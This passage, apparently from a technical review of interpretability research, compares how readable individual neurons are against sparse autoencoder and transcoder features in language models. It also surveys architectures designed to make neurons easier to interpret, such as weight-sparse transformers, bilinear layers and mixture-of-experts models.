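$$\lVert \mathrm{FF}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i .$$

Here $x$ is the vector that enters the feed-forward layer and $\mathrm{FF}(x)$ is the layer's real output. A transcoder is itself a feed-forward layer, but it is wider and has fewer active units. Like a neuron, each unit has input weights (its encoder vector, $e_i$) and output weights (its decoder vector, $d_i$).

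This makes connections between layers easy to read. If unit $i$ is in an earlier layer and unit $j$ in a later one, the direct contribution of $i$ to the input of $j$ on the same token is

$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j).$$

The activation $z_i$ changes with the text, but $d_i \cdot e_j$ depends only on the weights. If this product is 0.5 and unit $i$ has an activation of 4, unit $j$ receives 2 from unit $i$. Autoencoders on either side of a feed-forward layer have no such fixed number, because one unit affects another through thousands of neurons, each with its own activation function. A unit for Polish surnames might matter for a later unit in one sentence and not in the next. Neurons without gates also have fixed connections, given by the dot product of one neuron's output weights with another's input weights. Fixed connections are therefore an argument for transcoders over autoencoders, but not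 over neurons.

### The case for learned features

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 units on 8 billion activation vectors, and examined one with 4,096 units most closely.

One of its units responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the unit is active. That share rises from 25% where the unit is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5. No neuron does anything similar. When the researchers searched every neuron's top 20 examples for Arabic script, they found only one example. The neuron most correlated with the unit responds to a mixture of non-English languages. In a second model, trained from different random weights, they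 found a unit whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with the Arabic unit's.

The same autoencoder has a unit for base64. The small SoLU model described earlier had a neuron for base64, but the closest neuron in this model also fires on code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses. Its correlation with the unit is only 0.18.

The researchers chose these examples because they are easy to check, so they also scored a random sample. One of them rated units and neurons without knowing which was which. To avoid the weakness of the SoLU test, the rater judged examples from the whole range of activations, which was divided into eleven bands, and covered 412 bands from 162 units and neurons. The score reflected how confident and specific the explanation was, and whether the activations and output weights fitted it. The researchers considered a score above 8 quite interpretable. The median was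 12 for the units and 0 for the neurons, meaning the rater could not even form a hypothesis about the typical neuron.

Automated tests gave the same result. Claude wrote explanations from examples, then used them to predict activations on new text, again across the whole range. Its predictions were better for learned features than for neurons. Claude also judged whether a given token was one that the feature or neuron promotes. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

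The difference is large, but only one person did the rating, and the model is tiny. A layer with 512 neurons has to model all of the text it sees, so its neurons may share features much more than those of a larger model. The autoencoder also loses some of the layer's information. Replacing the neurons' activations with its reconstruction preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to predicting text, while the largest autoencoder, with 131,072 units, preserved 94.5%.

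Dunefsky and colleagues applied transcoders to models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In a blind rating of 50 units of each type from Pythia-410M, they could interpret 41 transcoder units and 38 autoencoder units. The test did not include neurons.

Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoder units with neurons on one task. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 Small should continue with a number above 37, and earlier work had traced much of this ability to one feed-forward layer near the end of the model. The researchers ranked the layer's neurons, and the units of its transcoder, by how much their activations varied over 100 such prompts, then kept only the top few and set the rest to zero. A handful of transcoder units recovered most of the model's performance, and matching them took many more neurons. The transcoder's advantage disappeared when the researchers included the unit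 ranked 24th, which raised the model's scores for all the years about equally, and returned when they removed that unit.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to neurons. A neuron whose activation varies a lot can still have little effect if its output weights have little to do with years. Setting thousands of GELU neurons to zero also removes their average contribution to the output, whereas a transcoder can keep that average in its constant term $b_{\text{dec}}$.

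In another test, the researchers tried to work out what a unit does without reading any text that activates it. They followed its connections back to the first layer and looked up which tokens the units there respond to. For one unit, these were an opening bracket, surnames, years and a semicolon. The researchers guessed that it fires on semicolons in lists of citations, and the examples that activated it most included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

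### The case for neurons

The early comparisons did not show how well neurons would do on the tests that later became standard for autoencoders. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) ran these tests on several models in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. The table shows four results for the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. The "top 10" version keeps only the ten strongest neurons on each token and sets the others to zero.

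| | Explanation score | Output variance explained | Absorption (lower is better) | Detecting concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.782 | 0.699 | 0.087 | 0.846 |
| Transcoder | 0.790 | 0.637 | 0.025 | 0.854 |
| All neurons | 0.710 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.827 |
| Top 10 neurons | 0.772 | 0.160 | 0.000 | 0.768 |
| Random network | 0.679 | 1.000 | 0.007 | 0.798 |

The explanation score comes from a yes-or-no test like those described earlier, so random guessing scores about 0.5. Absorption measures whether a simple concept, such as "starts with S", is spread over several units. The last column shows the accuracy of classifiers trained on the activations.

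The explanation scores for neurons and learned features differ by far less than the uncertainty reported for each score, about ±0.27. The scores were also close for Llama-3.1-8B, at 0.817 for the autoencoder, 0.751 for all neurons and 0.807 for the top 10.

But the table is less favourable to neurons than the paper's title suggests. With all activations included, neurons score closer to the random network than to the autoencoder. Keeping only the top 10 neurons closes most of the gap with the autoencoder without changing any weights, so the gap must come mostly from weaker activations. The top 10 are easy to describe, but they explain only 16% of the variance in the layer's output, so the weaker activations matter to the model and an account of the layer that omits them is far from complete.

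One of the researchers also read the ten examples that most strongly activated each of 200 units, 50 of each kind, without knowing where the units came from. A "superficial" unit responds to something like a particular word, and a "conceptual" unit responds to a topic or idea.

| | Superficial | Conceptual | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Top 10 neurons | 9 | 9 | 32 |
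| Sparse autoencoder | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder | 16 | 11 | 23 |

Neurons and autoencoder units were equally hard to read, with no clear pattern in about 70% of each. The transcoder had more readable units, 27 compared with 14. Chance would not usually produce a difference that large, but most of it comes from superficial units. Dunefsky and colleagues found patterns in 41 of 50 transcoder units, so either the models or the raters' standards differ a great deal.

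The two methods can find different things even when their scores are similar. Ye and colleagues matched each transcoder unit with the neuron whose output weights pointed in the most similar direction. Only 3.2% of the units had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with any neuron, and 66% had one below 0.3. The researchers could not tell whether the transcoder had split neurons into their separate meanings or produced patterns that the layer doesn't use.

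### About 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement

A neuron can be hard to describe and still be a good part to build an explanation from. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tests this by asking how many neurons one needs to account for a behaviour. The task is to choose between singular and plural verbs, and the measure $m$ is the logit of the correct form minus that of the wrong one. The researchers pick a set of neurons, fix all the others at their average activations, and see how much of $m$ is left:

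$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m_{\text{rest}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}}.$$

For $m_{\text{none}}$, every neuron is set to its average, and for $m_{\text{rest}}$, only the circuit's neurons are set this way. For example, if $m$ is 5 for the full model, 1 with every neuron at its average, 4.8 with only the circuit working, and 1.2 with only the rest working, then faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05. A perfect circuit would have a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

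In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 of the 458,752 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both, averaged over four types of sentence. Circuits made of autoencoder units were no smaller. The paper attributes the better result for neurons to two changes from earlier work.

One was to use neurons as this report defines them. Some earlier comparisons had instead used the coordinates of the layer's output, which are not a privileged basis. Circuits built from those coordinates had to be about 100 times as large as circuits built from neurons.

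The other change was a better way to pick the neurons, called RelP. It scores each one by

$$\Delta a \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a},$$

where $\Delta a$ is the difference in the neuron's activation between a sentence and its counterpart with the other number, such as "The parents" and "The parent". The derivative measures how sensitive the answer is to that neuron. In a deep model it can change erratically as activations change, so RelP computes it in a simplified copy of the model. This copy holds the attention weights, the rescaling factors and part of the activation function at the values they had on the original sentence. What remains is linear, except for the product of the gate and linear readings in each gated neuron. For a product of two readings, multiplying the derivative by the input gives twice the right amount, so RelP halves it. The simplified copy only ranks the neurons,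 and the researchers tested the resulting circuits on the real model. With integrated gradients, the method used to find knowledge neurons, neurons had still been somewhat worse than autoencoder units.

Experiments with two Gemma 2 models gave similar results. But all the sentences came from four templates, and the attention layers kept working while the researchers held neurons fixed. The result shows that few neurons carry the information about number in these sentences, but not what those neurons do elsewhere.

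### From Dallas to Austin

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* also traces a task with an intermediate step. A model can answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" by first identifying the state as Texas and then retrieving its capital, Austin. Lindsey and colleagues had found parts for both steps in a Claude model, using transcoders whose units can write to several later layers. The paper looks for similar parts among the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

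1. **Find the neurons.** The researchers kept every neuron responsible for at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely next tokens. This left 257, not counting 12 neurons that they had excluded because they were active on almost everything.
2. **Choose the readable ones.** They read the automated descriptions that Choi and colleagues had published for this model, and picked 23 neurons by hand.
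3. **Group them.** The 23 neurons fell into six groups that matched those in the Claude study.
4. **Steer each group.** They multiplied a group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4, chosen separately for each group, and looked at the model's answer.

| Group | Neurons | Some of the descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
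| Texas | 2 | – |
| Say a capital | 4 | all mention "capital" |
| Say Austin | 3 | words ending in "un" |

Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state, as expected if those neurons carry the result of the first step.

The labels fit less well than the diagram suggests. Neither "Dallas" neuron has a description specific to Dallas, and a neuron in the "Austin" group seems to respond to a sound or spelling. The researchers also knew which groups they were looking for when they chose the 23 neurons, and they left the other 234 out of the diagram. The steering results are better evidence than the labels because they don't depend on the descriptions being right.

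The researchers tested neuron 8079 in layer 23 more systematically. It belongs to the "say a capital" group, and its negative activations have the description 'the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals'. The researchers multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2 on 50 questions of this kind. For most questions, changing this neuron alone switched the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The model seems to have the state's name available, and the neuron helps determine whether it goes on to name the capital.

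### Transcoder units that copy neurons

If neurons and transcoder units can support such similar circuits, some of the units may simply be neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that this is often the case. They first split each gated neuron into two halves by sign, as described earlier. They call a transcoder unit a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions both match those of the same half-neuron:

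$$\cos(e,\; g_i \pm u_i) > 0.7 \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(d,\; \pm v_i) > 0.7 .$$

Here $e$ and $d$ are the unit's encoder and decoder vectors, and $g_i$, $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the neuron's gate, linear and output weights. Matches like this don't happen by chance, because random directions in a space this large are nearly perpendicular.

The next table covers 6 of the 13 public transcoders in the study. A "firing" is one unit being active on one token.

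| Transcoder for | Share of units, later half of layers | Share of firings, earlier half | Share of firings, later half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 3.6% | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.2% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.7% | 22% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1% | 24% | 34% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 9.4% | 46% | 55% |

Neuron features make up a small part of most transcoders, but on average they fire more than ten times as often as other units, so they account for much of the activity. In the second half of the layers, their share of firings ranged from 14% to 59% and was above 50% in 7 of the 13 transcoders. With a looser threshold of 0.6, the share ranged from 38% to 83% at the layer two thirds of the way through each model.

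However, a neuron feature is only an approximate copy of its neuron. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature fires about a third as often as its neuron, and only in contexts where the neuron also fires.

### Do the other units belong to the model?

A learned feature that reflects something real in the layer should reappear when the transcoder is trained a second time. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with only the random starting weights differing within each pair. They counted a unit as recurring if the other transcoder had a unit with similar encoder and decoder vectors. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

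| Units in the transcoder | Neuron features | Neuron features that recur | Other units that recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 8,100 | 94% | 9% |
| 256,000 | 14,200 | 89% | 3% |
| 1 million | 11,500 | 91% | 1% |

Making the transcoder 30 times as wide only raised the number of recurring units from 9,800 to 22,000. That is barely more than the 20,480 halves of the layer's 10,240 neurons.

A related test compares the transcoder's Jacobian with the layer's. The Jacobian is the matrix that records how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. Two networks can produce the same output on a token and still have different Jacobians if they compute it differently. The transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to the layer's, where 1 is a perfect match. The neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while all the other units together reached only about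 0.05.

Both results suggest that the other units help reproduce the layer's output without reflecting how the layer computes it. But part of the instability comes from the training method. In these transcoders, the other units often stayed close to their random starting directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48, so two runs with different starting points were bound to produce different units. When the researchers instead started the encoder vectors at neuron directions, most stayed there.

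A second training method, which learns a threshold for each unit instead of keeping a fixed number of units active, gave a very different result. In a transcoder with 262,000 units trained this way, about 67,000 units recurred and only about 13,000 were neuron features, so most of the stable units did not match any single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski report but don't explain this result, which counts against their broader claim that only neuron features correspond reliably to something in the layer.

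Their study of addition also gave mixed results. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. In a transcoder for that layer, 87 units write to the same directions, and removing their contributions lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Of these units, 63 closely match the neurons' output weights. Removing only those 63 lowered accuracy to 75.2%, while removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. The paper treats the 24 as by-products of incomplete training. But accuracy fell much further when they were removed along with the 63 than when the 63 were removed alone, so they can't be entirely irrelevant.

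### Where learned features still win

Word pairs are the clearest case. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common pairs, like the "social security" and "prime factors" discussed earlier. For each pair, they searched the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B for the single neuron and the single transcoder unit that best distinguished it from near misses, such as one of the words without the other. The text that most strongly activated each one contained the pair for 75.6% of the transcoder units and 0.0% of the neurons.

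Eight neurons together separated the pairs from the near misses almost perfectly, which fits what Gurnee and colleagues found for "social security". A transcoder can give such a combination its own unit, but whether it does depends on how it was trained. In Qwen 3 4B, the share was 21.7% for one kind of transcoder and 2.6% for another.

In a later layer, layer 22, three neurons fire on the Russian word for "red" when Gemma 3 4B translates it. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to words that sound like "red", such as "ted". One transcoder had units that fired only on "red". The output weights of one of these units were close to a weighted sum of four neurons' output weights, with a cosine similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the best single neuron. The largest weights in the sum were 0.68 for the "red" and "transparent" neuron and 0.38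 for the colour neuron. Here the transcoder combined several ambiguous neurons into a more specific unit, as its designers intended.

Transcoders are also better at reproducing a layer's output. In Gemma 3 4B, keeping only the strongest neurons gave a larger error than always predicting the average output. A trained linear correction reduced the error, but it stayed well above the transcoders' error. But with that correction, the neurons preserved the model's final predictions better than the transcoders did, so some of what a transcoder reproduces apparently makes little difference to those predictions. The comparison favours the neurons a little, because the researchers trained the correction partly to match the model's final predictions, whereas transcoders are normally trained only to match the layer's output.

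### Why the studies seem to disagree

The studies measured different things, often in different parts of a model.

| Study | Where | Which neuron activations | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | The only layer of a tiny model | Whole range | How easy each unit is to describe | Learned features far ahead |
| Dunefsky and colleagues | One late layer of GPT-2 Small | Those that vary most | Units needed for one task | Learned features ahead |
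| Ye and colleagues | Middle layers | All, or the top 10 | How easy each unit is to describe | Learned features slightly ahead, or level |
| *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* | All layers | Those that affect the answer | Units needed for one task | About level |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski | Mostly later layers | Strongest, split by sign | Several | Depends on the measure |

Much of the disagreement about readability comes from the range of activations tested. An autoencoder or transcoder sets most of its units to exactly zero on any token, while a gated neuron nearly always has at least a small activation. A test that samples a neuron's whole range therefore includes many weak activations that have no equivalent in a learned feature. Ignoring neuron activations below a cutoff makes the comparison more even but discards output that the model uses.

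The layer matters because neurons seem to share features more in early layers. In circuits built from transcoder units, neuron features made up at most a third of the units in the first third of each model's layers and usually more than 40% in the last third. So a study of word pairs in the first six layers and a study of verb endings near the output can reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

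The two kinds of measure also have different requirements. A neuron is easy to describe only if it doesn't fire on unrelated text, but it can be useful in a circuit as long as it matters on the prompts being studied. A neuron that fires on both plural nouns and chemical formulas would get a poor description, but it could still be one of the 200 that account for the choice of verb in sentences about parents and secretaries, where chemical formulas never appear. A circuit of neurons can therefore explain a model's behaviour on a narrow task even if many of those neurons have other meanings. Those other meanings would be a problem for someone who wanted to use the same neurons to monitor a model on all kinds of text.

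## Do a model's design and size change how readable its neurons are?

A model's design and size both affect how readable its neurons are. Researchers have built small language models whose neurons are much easier to label than those of ordinary models with the same loss, though some of these designs need far more computation. Mixture-of-experts layers, which developers adopted for performance, also seem to make neurons more selective. Larger models contain more neurons that are both selective and shared with other models, but these make up a smaller fraction of the total.

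### Bilinear layers

A bilinear layer is a gated layer without the activation function. A neuron with gate weights $g_i$ and linear weights $u_i$ has the activation

$$a_i = (x \cdot g_i)(x \cdot u_i).$$

Lee Sharkey suggested in 2023 that such layers would be easier to interpret, and Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, developed a way to do it. They choose an output direction $r$, such as the vector for one token, and ask how much the layer writes in that direction. The answer is

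$$\sum_i a_i\,(v_i \cdot r) = x^\top Q\, x = \sum_j \lambda_j\,(x \cdot q_j)^2,$$

where the matrix $Q$ depends only on the weights and on $r$. The vectors $q_j$ are the eigenvectors of $Q$ (after making it symmetric, which doesn't change the result), and the eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ give the strength and sign of their effects.

A single neuron with gate weights $(1, 0)$, linear weights $(0, 1)$ and an output of 1 in the chosen direction has activation $x_1 x_2$, which equals $\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$. For the input $(2, 1)$, this gives $2.25 - 0.25 = 2$. The rewriting is exact and requires no sample text. But each eigenvector can mix many neurons, so the method makes the layer readable but not its individual neurons.

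The clearest results come from image classifiers. For handwritten digits, the top eigenvectors look like pen strokes, and keeping only a few of them lowers accuracy by about 0.01%. Pearce and colleagues also trained a bilinear classifier to recognize images that resemble either one particular "1" or its negative, and a single eigenvector computed this similarity. The task suits the method, since a squared term responds equally to a pattern and its opposite. In a language model, they found a small circuit that reverses the sentiment of the next word after "not", but they used sparse autoencoders to get the input and output features.

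The cost in performance is small. Bilinear layers do better than ReLU layers at language modelling and almost as well as SwiGLU.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Another approach is to remove connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. Only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero in their sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons. The sparsity also gives the stream a privileged basis, because rotating the stream would make the zero weights nonzero.

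The researchers trained their models on Python code and wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed the rest of the model at its average activations. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

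The quotation-mark circuit is small enough to describe in full:

1. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron activates positively on both kinds of opening quotation mark. Another activates positively on double marks and negatively on single ones.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.
3. The sign of that value determines which mark the model predicts.

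A second circuit tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the text so far, so a very long list should dilute the signal. The model did fail to close long nested lists correctly, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Because this explanation correctly predicted behavior on new inputs, it has stronger support than a plausible label would.

Weight-sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues could not keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and don't expect them ever to match the most capable models. To partly get around this, they trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one and added maps between their activations. Changing a "quote type" value in the sparse model then changed the ordinary model's predictions as expected.

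*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the idea from neurons to single weights. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

### The Sparse Transformer testbed

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited the number of active neurons instead. Each feed-forward layer of their main model has 8,192 neurons, or 32 per dimension of the residual stream. After a ReLU, the layer keeps the eight largest activations and sets the rest to exactly zero. This is a stricter form of the idea behind SoLU, which only shrinks weak activations.

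The model has five layers and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by a language model. To measure readability, the researchers had a language model describe 100 random neurons. They then scored each description on 20 new texts, using a yes-or-no test like those described earlier, where guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per dimension | Active neurons per layer | Score |
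|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, narrow | 1 | no limit | 0.565 |
| Ordinary, same loss | 4 | no limit | 0.605 |
| Ordinary, same width | 32 | no limit | 0.667 |
| Sparse Transformer | 32 | 8 | 0.866 |

Extra width alone helped only a little, so most of the improvement came from the limit. The price is that the model needs eight times as many neurons to match the ordinary model's loss. Across 35 models with different widths and limits, the researchers found that the loss was roughly

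$$1.696 \cdot M^{-0.038} \cdot K^{-0.015},$$

where $M$ is the number of neurons per dimension and $K$ is the number allowed to be active. Lowering the limit from 64 to 8 therefore takes about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the loss the same.

The circuits were also small. For 14 of 15 test prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to give the correct token at least 95% of its usual probability, and the median circuit had 12 neurons.

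The researchers built the model to test other methods, because its output is always a sum of eight known contributions. Ordinary layers also output a sum of known contributions, but usually hundreds or thousands of them. The design doesn't guarantee that the eight neurons are meaningful, so using them as a "true" answer also depends on the readability scores.

Korznikov and colleagues used this reference to compare the two methods from the previous section. They gave a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder the correct number of units and of active units. The transcoder recovered the neurons' output weights with an average cosine similarity of 0.709, compared with 0.465 for the autoencoder. The autoencoder mostly missed the directions the layer uses, even though the layer fits an autoencoder's assumptions perfectly.

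The researchers also trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. When a neuron in the smaller layer was active, about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons accounted for 80% of that layer's activity. One neuron in the smaller layer combined four unrelated roles, including promoting words for body parts after "own" and time expressions after "upon". This shows that compression can produce polysemantic neurons, as superposition predicts. But the researchers imposed the compression, so the experiment doesn't show that neurons in ordinary models became polysemantic this way.

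### Sparsely gated linear neurons

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, takes the mixture-of-experts idea to its limit by making every expert a single neuron. The neurons have no activation function. A gating network gives each selected neuron a score $s_i$, and the layer computes

$$\sum_{i\ \text{selected}} s_i\,(x \cdot k_i)\,v_i.$$

The layer selects 128 neurons per token, in 16 groups of eight. To reduce computation, the gating network computes two lists of scores per group and assigns each neuron a different pair of scores, one from each list, so two lists of 100 scores are enough to rank 10,000 neurons. In the largest models, each token uses less than 0.1% of the feed-forward parameters.

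At equal compute, replacing every feed-forward layer with this design improved perplexity in models of up to 4 billion parameters. Adding an activation function raised perplexity in models with 1.2 billion parameters from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1, depending on whether it was ReLU, GELU or Swish. Choosing which neurons to use apparently provides all the non-linearity the layer needs. Memory use and training time can still differ at equal compute, though, and today's hardware favours dense layers.

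The evidence for readability comes from a much smaller, four-layer model trained on TinyStories. Schug compared which neurons the model selects for different tokens. The selection for "dog" resembled those for other animals, and the selections for character names resembled one another, but the closest matches for "wore" had no apparent connection. In prompts such as "The turtle was", Schug also replaced the model's selection for the noun with its selection for a different noun. This moved the prediction only moderately towards the other noun's adjective.

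These results describe groups of neurons. Schug did not score individual neurons or compare them with those of an ordinary model, so the results don't show whether these neurons have clear meanings.

### Neurons built from fuzzy logic

In Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, each unit computes two readings of its input, $A$ and $B$, and squeezes both into the range from 0 to 1. It then outputs

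$$A \cdot B \quad\text{("A and B")} \qquad\text{and}\qquad A\,(1-B) \quad\text{("A and not B")}.$$

If $A$ is 0.9 and $B$ is 0.2, the outputs are 0.18 and 0.72. In the main 125-million-parameter model, these units take up a quarter of each feed-forward layer's parameters, and ordinary GELU neurons take up the rest.

After two passes through the training data, Oskin's model had a perplexity of 18.36, compared with 18.32 for an ordinary model of the same size. It scored 79.0% on BLiMP, a grammar test, while the ordinary model scored 82.3%. Oskin trained only one model of each kind, so small differences may be noise.

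The model made little use of the logic its design allowed. Fewer than ten units clearly combined two informative readings, almost all of them in the first layer. One separated common function words from content words. In deeper layers, $B$ averaged about 0.5, which makes both outputs roughly half of $A$. The training objective determines whether a model uses this readable logic. When Oskin trained small networks on a different task, telling whether a list of bits contains an odd number of ones, the share of units using both readings jumped from 0.6% to 47.5% just as the networks learned the task.

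Using more logic units made training unstable. Models with logic units in half of each layer completed training, but one with three quarters logic units failed after about 136,000 steps, and one with only logic units failed after about 16,000.

Oskin later added units that keep a fading memory of earlier tokens, which raised the grammar score to 81.0%. Some of these units fire on a comparative and promote "than". They are easy to read, but they directly use information from other positions, so a layer containing them is not a feed-forward layer in the sense used here.

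| Design | Mechanism | Largest model tested | Cost in performance | Evidence of readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear layers | Product of two linear readings, no activation function | Image classifiers and language models | Slightly worse than SwiGLU | Eigenvectors that look like parts of digits |
| Weight-sparse transformers | About 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | Circuits about 16 times smaller |
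| Sparse Transformer | Only 8 of 8,192 neurons active per layer | 5 layers | 8 times as many neurons for the same loss | Description score of 0.866 against 0.605 |
| Sparsely gated linear neurons | 128 selected neurons per layer, no activation function | 4 billion parameters (4 layers for readability) | None at equal compute, but more parameters | Related words select similar neurons |
| Fuzzy logic | "A and B", "A and not B" | 125 million parameters | Similar perplexity, worse grammar | Fewer than ten clear logic units |

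### Could the readable parts hide unreadable ones?

The SoLU activation function made neurons look more readable, but the LayerNorm after it may have let other features through as small activations. Any design meant to make neurons readable could hide features in a similar way.

The Sparse Transformer rules out that route, because a later step can't scale up an activation of exactly zero. But its neurons could still have several meanings, since Bricken and colleagues found polysemantic neurons even when only one neuron per layer could be active. The description scores give some protection against this, because the test texts included weak activations as well as strong ones. The sparsely gated design also sets unselected neurons to zero, but without scores for single neurons, nobody knows how many meanings each has.

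In a bilinear layer, the eigenvectors together reproduce the output exactly, so a reader can miss only what is in the eigenvectors they skip, the many with small eigenvalues. These hardly mattered in the digit classifiers, but they might matter more in a language model, which has many rare features.

*Weight-sparse transformers* gives stronger evidence for specific tasks. The circuit for a task still works when the rest of the model is held at its average activations, and the model does badly on the task without that circuit. But Gao and colleagues found that only some of the neurons keep the same meaning on ordinary code. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several neurons that also had other functions.

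The objection applies most strongly to the fuzzy-logic layer. Three quarters of its units are ordinary neurons, and even a unit that clearly computes "$A$ and not $B$" is hard to interpret if $A$ and $B$ are mixtures of unrelated things.

Features could also move into the attention layers, which can do much of what feed-forward layers do, as the attention-only models showed. Of these five designs, only the weight-sparse one also constrains attention.

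### Has gating made neurons more selective?

Developers adopted gated neurons because they improve performance, and any effect on readability is incidental. Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, measured that effect on artificial data. Their inputs came from 25 groups, and in each group the correct output depended on a different coordinate. They trained networks with 4,096 neurons in one hidden layer and called a neuron specialized if its input weights pointed almost entirely in directions relevant to one group. For each specialized neuron, they measured what share of its squared activation came from that group. A neuron that responded equally to all groups would score 4%.

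| Activation | Active neurons that specialize | Average share from own group | Specialized neurons with over half from own group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16% | 65% | 66% |
| GELU | 78% | 44% | 46% |
| ReGLU (gated ReLU) | 44% | 95% | 96% |
| SwiGLU (gated Swish) | 58% | 67% | 72% |

Both gating and the exact zeros of ReLU made specialized neurons more selective. With SwiGLU, the gated version most current models use, these neurons were much more selective than with GELU and about as selective as with plain ReLU.

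This is weak evidence about language models, because text doesn't come in 25 separate groups. Even a selective gated neuron may need two descriptions, because of the opposite effects Gerstner and Schütze pointed out.

### Are the neurons in mixtures of experts more selective?

An expert in a mixture-of-experts model receives only the tokens the router sends it, so its neurons process fewer kinds of text. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) reported more monosemantic representations in such models than in dense ones. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested the idea on full-sized language models.

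They tested 12 models on 58 concepts from grammar, LaTeX, code and ordinary text. For each concept, they trained classifiers on the activations of 1 to 64 neurons, the method Gurnee and colleagues had used on Pythia. In the mixture-of-experts models, the best single neuron often identified a concept almost perfectly. Dense models did worse, and the gap was widest when the classifiers used only one neuron.

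Total parameter count doesn't explain the gap well. OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token, did much better than the dense OLMo-7B, which uses all 7 billion. Selectivity also rose as models used a smaller share of their experts. Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter of its experts per token, did worse than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses under 2%, so its neurons might be even more selective, but the study did not include a model that large.

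The comparison favours mixtures of experts in two ways. The researchers tried every expert in every layer and kept the best, so a model with 64 experts per layer had 64 chances per layer where a dense model had one. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent it. If 95% of those tokens had the concept, a classifier that always predicted the concept would get an F1 score of 0.97 without using any neuron's activation. The router's choice is part of how these models work, but crediting it to a neuron makes the neuron look more selective than it is. As in the Pythia study, a neuron that tracks a concept well may also respond to other things.

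Herbst and colleagues suggest describing whole experts rather than individual neurons, which they don't claim are fully monosemantic. One expert in OLMoE, for example, works inside LaTeX formatting commands and promotes closing braces. A language model used such descriptions to tell an expert's texts from those of other experts in the same layer, and most F1 scores were above 0.8.

### What happens as models grow

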